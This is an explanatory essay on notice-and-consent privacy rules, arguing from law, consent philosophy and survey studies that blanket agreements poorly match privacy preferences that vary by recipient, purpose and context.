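# Notice-and-consent privacy rules and the assumption that privacy preferences are stable across contexts

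## How notice and consent works, and the argument against blanket agreements

Notice and consent is a rule in privacy law and business practice that allows an organisation to use personal data if it first tells the person what it will do and the person agrees. Americans usually call it notice and choice. The notice is most often a privacy policy on a website or in an app. Consent is any act that the law or the contract treats as agreement, such as signing a form, tapping a button, or simply continuing to use the service.

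Blanket consent is one agreement that covers many uses, recipients or future occasions. Specific consent covers one stated purpose, and the person gives it separately from any other consent. Opt-in and opt-out rules determine what happens when a person does nothing. Under opt-in, the organisation may use the data only if the person says yes; under opt-out, it may use the data unless the person says no. Either rule can apply to one use or to many, so a single opt-in tap can cover dozens of uses and an opt-out switch can cover only one.

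### One agreement, step by step

A person in the United States who opens a Facebook account on a phone first enters a name, a birthday, a gender and a phone number or email address, according to the technology site Android Authority. The new user then types in a verification code and taps "I agree" to accept Facebook's terms and policies. That tap completes the sign-up and counts as blanket consent. Anyone who does not agree should not use Facebook at all, according to the *Terms of Service* of Meta, which owns Facebook. After sign-up, the app asks separately for access to the contact list and the camera roll. These are requests for specific consent, and the user can refuse either one and keep the account.

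The notice that goes with the tap is Meta's *Privacy Policy* (2025), in force since 16 December 2025. The policy lists the data Meta collects: posts and comments, messages (within the limits of the law), purchases, the time and length of visits, whether the mouse is moving, and reports from other companies about what the person does elsewhere. Meta's purposes include ranking the feed, choosing advertisements, fixing faults, security, research and developing AI. The recipients include advertisers, analytics partners, marketing vendors, outside researchers, the other Meta companies, a buyer if Meta sells the business, and police or civil litigants with a warrant or subpoena. Meta states that it never sells the information and that its partners must follow rules on how they use it.

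A US court has extended this kind of permission further. It held that the online advertising network DoubleClick needed permission only from the website a person visited, not from the person, according to the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation. The court compared the website to one party in a conversation, who is free to tell friends what the other party said.

The agreement also reaches uses that did not exist when the person made it. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) compares Meta's December 2025 policy with its predecessor for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes in platforms' terms. The revision brought conversations with Meta's AI features under the policy and added a new purpose, developing and improving that AI. For this purpose Meta lists public posts and comments as well as exchanges with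 the AI. Meta promises to notify users before material changes so that they can review the new policy before choosing to continue. Similarly, its terms of service bind anyone who keeps using the products after a change, according to the clause reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Meta Terms of Service*. Someone who tapped "I agree" in 2015 therefore in effect accepts the new purpose by logging in again.

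Withdrawing consent can take several separate steps. Meta offers settings for advertising and for data about activity outside its products, along with tools to download or delete information. For a user who rejects changed terms, the remedy Meta names is to delete the account. Even then, Meta keeps some information for as long as it needs it to meet legal obligations or protect its own interests. European law gives a firmer right to withdraw, but APDCAT, the Catalan data protection authority, explains that withdrawal leaves earlier processing valid. A person who withdraws can ask the organisation to delete the data in a separate request.

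### Where the rule came from

Consent originally had a narrower role than it does in the Facebook sign-up. In 1973, an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) produced *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, a report on how computers were changing record-keeping. Only one of its five principles of fair information practice mentions consent. It requires that people have a way to stop information that an organisation obtained for one purpose from being used for another without their consent. The other principles concern secret record systems, access, correction and reliability. The committee saw nothing unfair in trading some privacy for a benefit, but added that "both parties to the exchange should participate in setting the terms," which people who tap "I agree" do not do.

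Congress did not enact the committee's proposed code. The law professor John Rothchild (2018) points out in *Against Notice and Choice* that the code also left open whether silence could count as consent, which is the difference between opt-in and opt-out. He traces the idea from there into the *Guidelines on the Protection of Privacy and Transborder Flows of Personal Data*, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, adopted on 23 September 1980. The guidelines ask for the person's knowledge or consent at collection only "where appropriate" (OECD, 1980). An organisation collecting data must state its purposes by the time of collection, and may later pursue other purposes that are not incompatible with them. Any use beyond that needs consent or the authority of law, in both the original and the 2013 edition (OECD, 2013).

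The American version for online business took shape at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. In *Privacy Online*, the FTC's report to Congress, Landesberg, Levin and colleagues (1998) called notice the most fundamental principle. They wrote that a notice should state who is collecting the data, what data the organisation collects and how, what it will be used for, who may receive it, whether the person has to supply it, and how the organisation protects it. Choice concerned secondary uses, those beyond what the transaction needs, and could involve more than a single yes or no. In one example, a customer chooses separately about the company's own mailing list and a marketing list that it sells to others.

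Websites fell far short of this in practice. The FTC surveyed more than 1,400 of them in March 1998 and found that over 85% collected personal information, while only 14% of the commercial sites in its random sample gave any notice and about 2% had a comprehensive privacy policy. The FTC (2000) then asked Congress for a law requiring notice, choice, access and security. No general federal law followed, but a California statute of 2003 requires commercial sites that collect Californians' data to post a privacy policy, and Rothchild reports that most commercial sites comply. Notices therefore became nearly universal, but sites mostly did not offer the separate choices.

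In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes consent only one of six legal grounds for using personal data. The others are a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and legitimate interest, which applies unless the person's own interests and rights outweigh the organisation's interest. When an organisation relies on consent, the GDPR's definition requires a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes". Arguments about flawed consent don't apply when an organisation relies on one of the other grounds. For example, a bank that keeps records because the law requires it is not relying on what its customers want, so a defect in their consent does not make the record-keeping wrong.

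### The argument

The case against blanket consent has four premises.

1. Consent justifies a use of data because it expresses what the person wants.
2. A blanket agreement takes one answer for many uses.
3. What people want differs among those uses.
4. People cannot easily correct the mismatch afterwards.

From these it follows that blanket consent fails to express what people want for many of the uses it covers.

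A blanket agreement requires one answer for many uses of a person's data, so it can match their preferences exactly only if they would accept every use or refuse every use. For example, if an agreement covers ten uses and the person would accept seven of them when asked about each separately, a yes allows three uses they would refuse, and a no forbids seven they would accept. The minimum number of mismatches is always the smaller of the number of uses they would accept and the number they would refuse. This count simplifies by treating all uses alike, but one disclosure to an employer may matter more to someone than the other nine uses together.

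In the Facebook case the single answer carries even less information, because it also decides whether the person gets the account. A person can reasonably tap "I agree" whenever the account is worth more to them than the combined harm of all the uses, so the tap does not show which uses they mind. Switching to another site rarely helps. Rothchild examined the privacy policies of the 25 most visited commercial websites and found that 23 shared user data with third parties and 24 let advertising networks collect it.

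The argument's first premise, that consent works by expressing what a person wants, is its philosophical one. The GDPR's word "wishes" fits this premise, and *Informed Consent* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) similarly describes the aim of consent laws as empowering people to make privacy choices in their best interests. But a defender of blanket consent can answer that consent is a permission, and that people often give permission for a package they only partly like. If that is right, the argument fails at its first premise, however much preferences vary.

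Whether an agreement takes one answer for many uses depends on its design. Device permissions at sign-up and Meta's advertising settings let a user answer some questions separately. The objection to blanket agreements applies to the uses that no such control covers.

The claim that people's privacy preferences differ from use to use is empirical. A preference is stable in this sense if it stays the same when the recipient or purpose changes. A person whose views have not changed in ten years can still want a doctor to have information that an employer must not see. Testing the claim requires comparing the same person's answers across recipients or purposes. Differences between people are not enough, because one blanket answer each would suit both someone who shares everything with everybody and someone who shares nothing with anybody. In *Taste for Privacy*, Lovato, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues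 (2026) compared answers across recipients but not purposes. They asked US college students how comfortable they were sharing identifiable data with each of 17 kinds of institution or person, from friends to the police. They write that current privacy models assume stable individual preferences, so notice and consent may be unable to capture the range of what people want.

Correcting the mismatch afterwards may not be easy. *Enhancing Privacy, Neglecting Harms* (2026), an analysis of real privacy incidents, identified no case in which a person consented voluntarily and the first transfer of their data was the violation. Where people had consented voluntarily, the violations came later, as the data moved on to other parties. By then the person may not know who holds a copy, let alone how to get it back. The finding also supports consent, which seems to work reasonably well for the recipient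 the person deals with directly. Because the study looked only at incidents, it cannot show how common mismatches are among ordinary agreements where nothing went visibly wrong.

The strength of the argument against blanket agreements depends on how much people's answers vary from one use to another. If most people would give the same answer to nineteen uses out of twenty, a blanket agreement might be a sensible convenience with one exception to handle. Any single answer would serve them poorly if their answers split evenly.

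### A different objection: nobody reads the notice

The more familiar complaint about notice and consent is that people do not read what they agree to. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that reading a privacy notice brings little benefit for the attention it takes, because the notice is long, the harm is uncertain and far off, and one person's decision is unlikely to change the outcome. Economists call the resulting behaviour rational inattention. The same work calls consent a legal fiction when the law deems it "informed" merely because someone displayed a notice.

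People who read a privacy notice may still not understand it. The Centre for Internet and Society's *A Critique of Consent in Information Privacy* cites a review of 23 corporate privacy notices, most of which required about fifteen years of schooling to understand on a first reading. It also cites the communication scholar Joseph Turow, who found that many people take the words "privacy policy" alone as a promise that the site will not share their information.

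Nissenbaum (2011) argued in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* that better notices don't fix a deeper flaw, the assumption that people can understand every relevant fact when they agree. The reuse of old data illustrates her point. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) gives the example of generative AI, where developers train models on data that people provided earlier for something else. Nissenbaum's own theory, contextual integrity, judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting it belongs to.

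These are all failures of knowledge, and the four-premise argument does not depend on any of them. A user could read the whole of Meta's policy before signing up, understand every line and foresee every consequence. She might be content for Meta to rank her feed and study crashes in the app, but not want her public comments used in AI development or her exchanges with the AI to influence the advertisements she sees. She would know exactly which uses do not fit her preferences, but unless a setting covered each of them, she could not refuse them and keep the account.

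The two objections therefore call for different solutions, which can conflict. Shorter policies and plain summaries would help people who do not read the policies, but not her. Separate questions about each use would help her, but they would also increase the number of requests that everyone else already ignores. This would add to consent fatigue, the tendency to answer without thought when there are too many requests.

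## Whether consent records a preference or grants a permission

People often want something without allowing it, or allow it without wanting it, but the first premise of the argument against blanket consent treats wanting and allowing as the same thing. A patient can dread an operation and still consent to it. A homeowner may be happy for her neighbour to use the garden without ever having told him that he can. Philosophers who write about consent mostly mean allowing, which releases someone from a duty, such as the duty to stay out of your house, so that an act that would have wronged you no longer does.

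Accounts of consent disagree about what releases another person from a duty. On attitudinal accounts, it is a state of mind. Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, hold that the right attitude is itself consent, and that it can change the morality of another person's conduct even if nobody communicates it. On performative accounts, consent is an act directed at someone else, like a promise or an order, so a thought alone is not enough. Manson (2016), in *Permissive Consent*, also describes a hybrid position, on which consent requires both a mental act and behaviour that signals it. The GDPR's definition looks like the hybrid, since the person must indicate their wishes "by a statement or by a clear affirmative action".

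The first premise is wrong as it stands on either account, although the attitudinal account sounds closer to it. The attitude in question is a decision to set aside a right, and people make such decisions reluctantly, for money or to please a friend. A preference that nobody acts on is also not consent. *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent* (Ichikawa 2022) discusses a car owner who is willing to let anyone use the car but has never expressed this. A stranger who breaks in and takes it for a drive acts without consent, even though the owner doesn't mind. In the same way, a survey showing that every customer would be happy to share their data would not give a company their consent.

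In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), Manson and O'Neill explain consent as a way to waive obligations. A surgeon must ask because cutting someone open would otherwise breach an obligation, which the patient can waive for that operation. How demanding the consent should be depends on what the patient is waiving, so heart surgery calls for more than a pulse check. According to *Advance research directives*, the waiver also means that a bystander who sees the surgeon at work has no duty to step in.

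### A car for the weekend

Suppose a woman tells a friend, "You can have the car for the weekend," and he spends both days delivering parcels for pay. She had never considered that he might do this, and on Monday she is annoyed. Did she permit him to use the car for deliveries?

Her intention doesn't settle the question, because she had no intention about parcels one way or the other. If consent covered only what the giver had in mind, it would cover almost nothing. Manson's handbook entry *The Scope of Consent* gives the example of a blood test. The patient has no idea that the syringe comes from Scotland, so she cannot have intended to permit a Scottish syringe, yet nobody thinks the clinician wronged her. Every act has countless features that neither party knows about. Manson's solution, which he takes from Hurd, is to look only at the kinds of act that need permission, which include puncturing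 someone's skin but not using Scottish goods.

The borrower does well on that test, because taking and driving the car needed her permission and she gave it. Delivering parcels does not in itself need her permission, so it resembles the Scottish syringe. The result is different for a demolition derby, an example from *The Scope of Consent* (Bromwich 2023), a review of a book by the philosopher Tom Dougherty. Wrecking someone's property is a separate wrong, and lending a car does not give permission for it.

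This may be too kind to the borrower. Manson accepts that the test is incomplete, because people can make a feature matter by mentioning it. If she had said "but not for work", the deliveries would have been outside her consent. If she had thought it but kept quiet, the attitudinal account implies that he wrongs her, though blamelessly, while the performative account implies that he doesn't wrong her, provided that she could easily have spoken up. Manson leaves this dispute open, but he observes that all communication relies on shared background knowledge, and that anyone who wants something out of the ordinary ought to say so. For example, a shopper who asks for five red apples doesn't have to tell the shopkeeper not to throw them.

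An owner who lends her car "for the weekend" has said when it must come back but not what it may be used for. Where a person's words and private thoughts conflict, though, the words seem to determine what is permitted. In an example from Woodard's *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, an owner lending out a summer house says "Please, bring your dog!" while picturing a golden retriever. The guest has a Labrador, and intuitively the permission covers it, even if the owner privately meant to exclude Labradors. Similarly, Bromwich describes a lender who offers her car only because she wrongly believes it won't start. If the permission depended on her intention, the friend who drives it away would do so without her consent, which is hard to believe.

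In *The Scope of Consent*, Dougherty (2021) concludes from cases like these that the limits of consent depend on evidence. Roughly, an act falls within someone's consent if the evidence already available to the recipient and the further evidence he has a duty to gather support the interpretation that she meant to cover it. This evidence includes conventions, past dealings and what he knows about her. How much he must find out depends on what is at stake. The borrower could have texted her to ask, and he had good reason to do so if her insurance excludes commercial driving. Under Dougherty's principle, the deliveries probably fell outside her consent.

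The critics mostly object to how much this leaves to judgement. Bromwich argues that the principle depends heavily on the word "reasonable", since it does not settle which evidence the parties must reasonably accept. Woodard adds that it offers little guidance in a real dispute, where the parties disagree about exactly that. Ichikawa objects more fundamentally that Dougherty mistakes evidence of consent for consent itself. If a patient agrees to a biopsy in faltering English, the doctor should double-check. But on Dougherty's principle there is no consent until the doctor has enough evidence, so a doctor who then gathers it creates the consent, though the patient has done nothing further. It seems better to say, as Ichikawa does, that the patient did consent and that a doctor who goes ahead without checking is reckless. On either view, an organisation deciding what it may do with people's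 data acts wrongly if it relies on a doubtful reading of what they agreed to without checking.

Now suppose that by Saturday night the lender wishes she had kept the car. Her wish alone does not end the loan. She has to call it off, and doing so does not make Saturday's driving wrongful. Manson notes that people can regret consent without undermining it, and Ichikawa distinguishes expressing a preference from revoking a permission. Guests do not become trespassers when their host yawns and says it's getting late. A change in preference therefore does not cancel consent. In this respect consent resembles a signed contract, although a contract would usually hold her to the whole weekend, whereas she can ask for a borrowed car back.

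### A medical record

Suppose a patient tells a hospital that it may use her record for her care. A specialist she has never met then reads it. She did not foresee this, but her consent plainly covers it. An insurer then asks the hospital for a copy.

*Consent as a compositional act*, which builds on Manson and O'Neill, divides every consent into the person who gives it, the thing they consent to and the agent who receives it. Medical confidentiality governs who may learn what, so a new recipient generally needs a new permission. Manson applies the same limit to biobanks, which are collections of samples and data that researchers reuse. Broad consent to research covers studies the donor has never heard of, but it does not cover selling the data or giving it to the police or insurers.

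Even if consent is a permission, how people's preferences vary by recipient is evidence of what they meant to permit. If a hospital knows that most patients would refuse to share their information with an insurer, it cannot reasonably read a general yes as including insurers. But this does not protect a patient with an unusual objection, such as to a particular specialist, who would have to speak up.

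O'Neill (2001) had earlier taken a stricter view of how far consent reaches. *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* argued that people consent to a proposal under some description, and that their consent does not extend to its consequences or even to closely related descriptions. Someone can agree to a genetic test without having consented to bad news. She inferred that consent can legitimate "rather little". Manson would reply that agreeing differs from permitting, since the patient permitted a blood test that used a Scottish syringe without ever agreeing to the syringe. He seems right about features that nobody has a duty to ask about. O'Neill's warning matters when a bland description conceals a feature that does need permission, for instance if a form mentions "service improvement" and the hospital sells the records to pay for it.

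Lending a record is also harder than lending a car, because copies can stay with everyone who received them. O'Neill repeats an estimate that 52 people have legitimate access to a patient's file in an average British hospital, a figure she doubts but finds telling. Some of the information also belongs to other people. If a young adult tests positive for Huntington's disease, a parent who has no symptoms yet will develop it too, and that parent may have chosen not to know. For such cases O'Neill suggests public approval of the system that handles the data, and more limited individual consent to particular uses within it. People should also have simple ways to check what happens to their information.

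On Manson's account, the person consenting must also know, at least, that the act is of a kind that would otherwise breach her rights. If a form lets a hospital share records with "partners", and the patient has no idea that these include insurers, it is doubtful that she permitted sharing with insurers. Courts often avoid this difficulty through what lawyers call the duty to read. As Sloan explains in *Beyond notice and choice*, a court treats someone who had an adequate opportunity to read the terms as knowing them. That seems fair for a one-page loan agreement, but much less so for a privacy policy that hardly anyone could follow.

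### Solove's murky consent and Elvy's reply

In *Murky Consent*, the American law professor Daniel Solove (2024) accepts that consent is a permission but denies that most privacy consent counts as consent. He borrows Hurd's phrase "moral magic" for the way consent turns a theft into a gift. He argues that doing nothing after a notice is posted indicates nothing, and that people who do click "accept" are often under pressure or unable to judge the risks. Better forms will not fix this and may make things worse, since a company with a documented click feels entitled to do more with the data.

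Solove's alternative is "murky consent", a weak licence that a regulator or court can find invalid. Organisations that rely on it have four duties. They must obtain consent in a way that suits the risk. A notice may be enough for trivial uses, but risky uses call for opt-in, and the riskiest call for warnings that slow people down. They must also put people's interests ahead of their own. Finally, they must not defeat people's reasonable expectations or create an unreasonable risk to them or to society, and consent to a use that does either is invalid. Solove gives the example of a company that adds AI training to its privacy notice. If people would not reasonably expect that use, neither the notice nor an opt-in click covers it. The company would need to obtain real consent or find another legal basis.

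Solove considers abolishing privacy consent and rejects the idea as too paternalistic, because some people want to trade their data for discounts and the law lets people make many foolish choices elsewhere. However, the more the four duties ensure that every use is acceptable, the less a person's own answer matters. The duty to respect reasonable expectations also applies a shared standard based on social norms, so it protects people from surprises but does not reflect what each person wants. It does not help someone who dislikes an ordinary use.

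In an invited response, the law professor Stacy-Ann Elvy agrees with much of this but thinks Solove gives up on contract law too early. Elvy (2024), in *Privacy Law's Consent Conundrum*, points to courts that look closely at what an online customer could have noticed. Her main example is *Berkson v. Gogo*, a 2015 case about the terms of use of an in-flight internet company. The court there asked four things:

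- whether the site made clear that the customer was agreeing to more than an offer of goods or services;
- whether the terms were easy to find;
- whether the design of the sign-up step hid their importance;
- whether the company drew attention to terms that would change what a reasonable customer takes her rights to be.

Under this approach, a person who knows that a policy exists and clicks once to agree may have consented to only some of its provisions. The idea is an old one in contract law. Elvy's footnotes quote the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn, who held that blanket assent extends only to "not unreasonable or indecent terms" that leave the bargain's reasonable meaning intact.

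Other courts have been less demanding, and some presume that anyone who registers on a site knows she is accepting its terms. Solove worries that contract law would lend more authority to a fiction, because companies can write the terms in their own favour. The *Berkson* questions help against buried terms, but they do less for a user who sees an unwelcome clause in large print and accepts it because she needs the service. On the permission view she has agreed to it, unless the pressure was bad enough to invalidate her consent. Elvy concedes that consent cannot protect people by itself and that the law should sometimes remove the option to consent, as California does by voiding contract terms that waive the privacy rights in its consumer statute.

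### Honouring a broad yes

If consent is a permission, a person can also choose to give a broad one. Sheehan, Thompson and colleagues (2019), in *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research*, call it a fallacy that only specific consent is valid. People ask a friend to order for them in a restaurant, or get married without knowing what they are committing themselves to, and nobody thinks they have lost their autonomy. Bruns and Winkler (2024), in *Dynamic consent*, argue similarly against replacing broad consent in medical research with a request for every study. Some donors want to support research generally and trust others with the details. Rejecting their consent as too vague and asking them about each study overrides that choice, even if the aim is to respect it.

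There is some evidence that the public sees it similarly. In *Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs*, a survey about a fictional donor called Jane, respondents judged her consent valid whether she had received broad or specific information, though specific information scored somewhat higher (an average of 6.49, compared with 5.79 for broad). Whether they thought the process supported her autonomy depended on whether it fulfilled her preferences about what should happen to the eggs. Respondents apparently cared about preferences without requiring a detailed description of each use.

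Bruns and Winkler's second argument is weaker. They imagine a donor, Melvin, who rejects a study by pressing the wrong button, on a whim, or because a woman leads it, and they deny that respect for autonomy requires researchers to honour such choices. But people do not normally need a good reason to refuse permission. Manson describes the power to consent as "radically discretionary", so that people may use it for bad reasons or none, and a car owner who refuses to lend on a whim has still refused. The argument would also count against broad consent that someone gave without thinking. As Manson allows, researchers can fairly decline to negotiate unworkable conditions and offer a plain choice between taking part and staying out.

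In the restaurant example, the diner's broad consent depends on knowing the friend, having some idea of how the friend will choose, and being able to expect the friend to consider her tastes. Sheehan and colleagues say that people who delegate should know what values and goals will guide the later decisions, and Bruns and Winkler defend broad consent only alongside ethical review and a right to withdraw at any time. Few commercial privacy policies offer anything comparable to ethical review.

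## What it would mean for privacy preferences to be stable across contexts

Someone might want their doctor, but not their employer, to have certain information, and hold that preference for ten years. The preference is stable over time but varies with who receives the information, so it makes little sense to call a privacy preference stable or unstable without saying in what respect.

### Four kinds of stability

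A preference is stable over time if the person would give the same answer next year. An agreement with no end date relies on this, since nobody asks again. A preference is stable across recipients if the answer is the same whoever gets the information. Clauses that allow sharing with unnamed "partners" rely on this. A preference is stable across purposes if the answer doesn't depend on what the recipient does with the information. Meta relies on this when it adds AI development to the uses that an old agreement covers. A preference is stable across ways of asking if the person gives the same answer whether a box starts out ticked or empty.

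A blanket agreement relies on preferences being stable across recipients, purposes, time and ways of asking. Consent to one recipient for one purpose relies only on the last two, and renewing it regularly would make stability over time matter less. Every consent rule needs preferences to be stable across ways of asking, because otherwise people's answers partly reflect the design of the form.

A preference can be stable in any one of these ways without being stable in the others. For example, a man who trusts nobody with his data until his first child is born, and everybody from then on, has preferences that are stable across recipients but not over time.

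### The five parts of an information flow

The word "context" is also ambiguous. In 2012 the Obama White House proposed a privacy bill of rights that included "respect for context", and both industry and campaigners cautiously welcomed it. In *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, Nissenbaum (2015) suspects they agreed only because they read the phrase differently. A context could be a technical platform, a company's business model, an industry, or a social domain such as healthcare, education or family life. She argues for the social domain. If a company's business model defines the context, the company can change what counts as respectful by changing its model.

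Nissenbaum describes a flow of information within a social domain by five parts. Three are the actors, who are the sender, the recipient, and the subject (the person the information is about). The other two are the type of information and the "transmission principle", meaning the terms on which the information moves. In her example, a mortgage applicant signs a waiver that lets the bank get a credit report from the credit bureau Equifax. Equifax is the sender, the applicant is the subject, the bank is the recipient, the contents of the report are the type of information, and the signed waiver sets the terms.

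Ana is content with this arrangement. She may feel differently if one part changes and the other four stay the same:

- The sender changes if her former husband passes the same report to the bank.
- The subject changes if the report is about her brother. Ana may not mind, but it is now his waiver that counts.
- The recipient changes if Equifax sends the report to her employer.
- The type of information changes if Equifax sends a list of her pharmacy purchases.
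- The terms change if the bank buys the report without asking her.

Purpose is not listed as a separate part of an information flow, so it is simplest to treat it as one of the terms. If the bank used the report to advertise credit cards to Ana, the sender, subject, recipient and type of information would stay the same. The flow would differ only if its terms included what the bank may do with the report. A preference is stable across contexts if it survives a change in any of these five parts. The date and wording of the question are not part of the flow, so stability over time and across ways of asking concerns what happens when all five parts stay the same.

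In an experiment reported in *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data*, participants decided whether to share psychological test data that identified them, with real money and real sharing at stake. Their choices depended on the terms, and they were less willing to share when the recipient could profit by trading the data with a third party.

Nissenbaum treats consent as only one of the terms on which information can be shared. Information can also be shared in confidence, because the law requires it, or in exchange for money or other information. She argues that people who define privacy as control over one's information mistake one aspect of the right for the whole of it, and that control always concerns particular recipients and types of information. A blanket agreement records the subject's consent but leaves most of the other details open.

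### What is appropriate and what one person wants

Nissenbaum's theory is about norms, which determine which information flows are appropriate in a given domain. A preference is what one person wants to happen to their information. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Agent, Not Me*, draw the same distinction between a community's consensus and the everyday decisions of individuals. A person's preference can be stricter or looser than the norm. Someone may accept that the tax office should learn her salary from her employer and still wish that it didn't. Someone else may be happy for a friend to pass on news of his divorce, although doing so would usually break a confidence.

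Guo and colleagues' study gives some idea of how far preferences depart from norms. They chose 60 situations in which someone breaks a privacy norm by passing on information. In one, a person tells a mutual friend about the new daily routine of a survivor of domestic violence. For each situation, a language model wrote nine versions of the message, varying the amount of detail and how easily a reader could identify the person it was about. The researchers asked 169 American adults to say yes or no to all nine versions in each of up to ten situations. Participants took the position of the sender, the subject or the recipient. For about half of them, the sender's AI assistant sent the message.

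*CIDER* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a paper that presents the same answers as a dataset, reports that participants accepted 49.9% of the versions. If preferences followed norms closely, most people would have refused most versions. The 49.9% figure exaggerates the gap between preferences and norms, because a vague message with no names may not break any norm, and participants accepted the vaguest version 74% of the time. But they accepted even the version with every detail and the person's full identity 29% of the time.

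### A model of discomfort

Suppose a survey asks how uncomfortable people would be if various recipients had their personal data, on a scale from 1 (very comfortable) to 7 (very uncomfortable). Lovato and colleagues used this scale in their survey of students. A simple model splits each answer into five terms:

discomfort of person *i* in context *c* = overall average + person effect + context effect + person-by-context effect + noise

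The person effect is how much more or less uncomfortable than average someone is across contexts. The context effect is how much more or less discomfort than average a context causes across people. The person-by-context effect is the part of a person's reaction to a particular context that the other two effects don't predict. Noise is whatever would change if the same person answered the same question again, such as the effect of a slip or a bad mood.

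Here are made-up answers for Ana and for two possible versions of a man called Ben.

| | Doctor | Employer | Police | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 5 | 6 | 4.33 |
| Ben, version A | 3 | 6 | 7 | 5.33 |
| Ben, version B | 6 | 3 | 7 | 5.33 |

If people would allow sharing when their answer is below 4, the neutral point, and refuse when it is above, then with Ben in version A, one default per context suits both people. The defaults would allow sharing with the doctor but not with the employer or the police. Ben is one point more uncomfortable than Ana in every context, which is a pure person effect, so they rank the recipients in the same order. The model reproduces every answer without a person-by-context effect. Ana's answer for the doctor, for example, is the sum of the overall average (4.83), her person effect (−0.5) and the doctor's context effect (−2.33), which is 2. Blanket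 consent would still serve both of them badly, because a yes would allow two uses they would both refuse and a no would keep their data from the doctor.

In version B, the same defaults go against Ben's preferences twice, by sending his data to a doctor he does not want to have it and withholding it from an employer he is happy to inform. His average is still 5.33, so a survey that measured only how private he is in general would not detect the difference.

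The person-by-context effect is an answer minus the person's average and the context's average, plus the overall average. *Personas Are Not People* (2026), a paper on how well language models can simulate people, calls this the interaction residual. In version B, it is 6 − 5.33 − 4 + 4.83 = 1.5 for Ben and the doctor, −1.5 for Ben and the employer, and zero for Ben and the police. In version A, differences between contexts account for 92% of the variance in the six answers, and differences between the two people account for the other 8%. In version B, contexts account for 44%, people for 8%, and the person-by-context effect for 48%.

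Blanket consent works when the person effect dominates. If Carla answers 1, 2, 2 and Dan answers 6, 7, 7, then 97% of the variance lies between the two people. Carla can consent once and Dan can refuse once, and both choices will fit their preferences in every context. It also matters how far people's answers are from the line between accepting and refusing. Someone who answers 3, 5, 5 needs to accept in one context and refuse in the others, while someone who answers 5, 7, 7 can refuse everything, even though both vary by two points.

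Each effect therefore supports a different kind of rule. A large person effect favours asking each person once. A large context effect favours a single default for everyone in each context, perhaps drawn from the norms that contextual integrity describes, with little need to ask. If the person-by-context effect is large, someone has to find out what each person wants in each context. Most surveys ask each question only once, so they cannot separate this last effect from momentary variation. Ben's 6 for the doctor could reflect a settled distrust or a bad morning, and only asking him again would show which.

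### The case for a general privacy trait

Researchers have long tried to measure how private a person is. The best-known measure came from Alan Westin, who ran more than thirty privacy surveys between 1978 and 2004. Woodruff, Pihur and colleagues (2014) describe his index in *Would a privacy fundamentalist sell their DNA for $1000*. People rate how far they agree with three statements: that consumers have lost all control over how companies use personal information, that most businesses handle this information properly, and that existing laws and practices protect consumers reasonably well.

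People who give the worried answer to all three are privacy fundamentalists, people who give it to none are unconcerned, and everyone else is a pragmatist. In a 2002 report on Westin's categories, fundamentalists think companies should not be able to acquire personal information for their own needs. The unconcerned think the benefits far outweigh any abuse. Pragmatists weigh the benefits and risks and consider how far they trust the company before deciding.

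This view has influenced policy. Martin and Nissenbaum (2016) write in *Measuring Privacy* that Westin's categories support regulation based on notice and choice. If people differ mainly in how much they value privacy, letting each of them accept or decline seems a sensible way to accommodate everyone. The Niskanen Center's policy essay *Against Privacy Fundamentalism in the United States* calls the index a useful tool for seeing past an overheated public debate, because people rank their values differently and more privacy is not always better when it means giving up something else.

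A defender of the trait view need not claim that a general attitude predicts every choice. A generally punctual person sometimes misses a train. Later scales are more careful than Westin's. The need-for-privacy scale that Guo and colleagues used has twelve items and aims to measure a tendency that holds across situations.

Their data are the best evidence for the trait view. When senders shared information about themselves, acceptance varied much more between participants than between situations (standard deviations of 1.43 and 0.55 on the log-odds scale). If an average participant accepts a message half the time, someone one standard deviation more accepting would accept it about 81% of the time, while a situation one standard deviation more acceptable would raise the average participant's rate only to about 63%. Participants also varied more than situations when senders shared information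 about others, but the gap was smaller (1.06 and 0.60). However, all 60 situations involved one person telling another something that a norm forbids, so the contexts were unusually alike. A study that included doctors, police and advertisers would probably find larger differences between contexts.

Westin's scheme is a weak basis for blanket consent. Pragmatists, by definition, decide case by case, so one answer cannot stand for all their decisions. They made up 58% of respondents in the 2001 survey and 64% in the 2003 survey.

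### Testing Westin's categories

Woodruff and colleagues tested whether the categories predict what people would do. They recruited 1,000 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and measured their general privacy attitudes. At least a week later, 884 of them took a second survey, in which each read three of twenty scenarios and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to go along with each. In one scenario, a marketing company offered $1,000 and free genetic testing for all of a person's present and future medical records. Others involved a shop's loyalty card and an app for sharing location with friends.

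After correction for the number of tests, the three groups did not differ significantly on any of the twenty scenarios. The categories explained 2% of the variance in the answers on average, ranging from 0% to 7%. Even 2% may overstate how much they explain, because randomly sorting the roughly 128 people who answered each scenario into three groups would explain about 1.6% on average.

The researchers then tested whether general attitudes matter more once people know what will happen to them. Participants rated the scenarios again, this time assuming a specific outcome, such as losing a job over a misleading genetic result or contributing to a cure for a deadly disease. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the 74 outcomes. Regrouping people with a clustering algorithm, or using three other measures of general privacy concern, did little to improve the predictions. People's judgements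 of the particular situation were better predictors. Each extra step in how risky a scenario seemed lowered the answer by about a third of a point.

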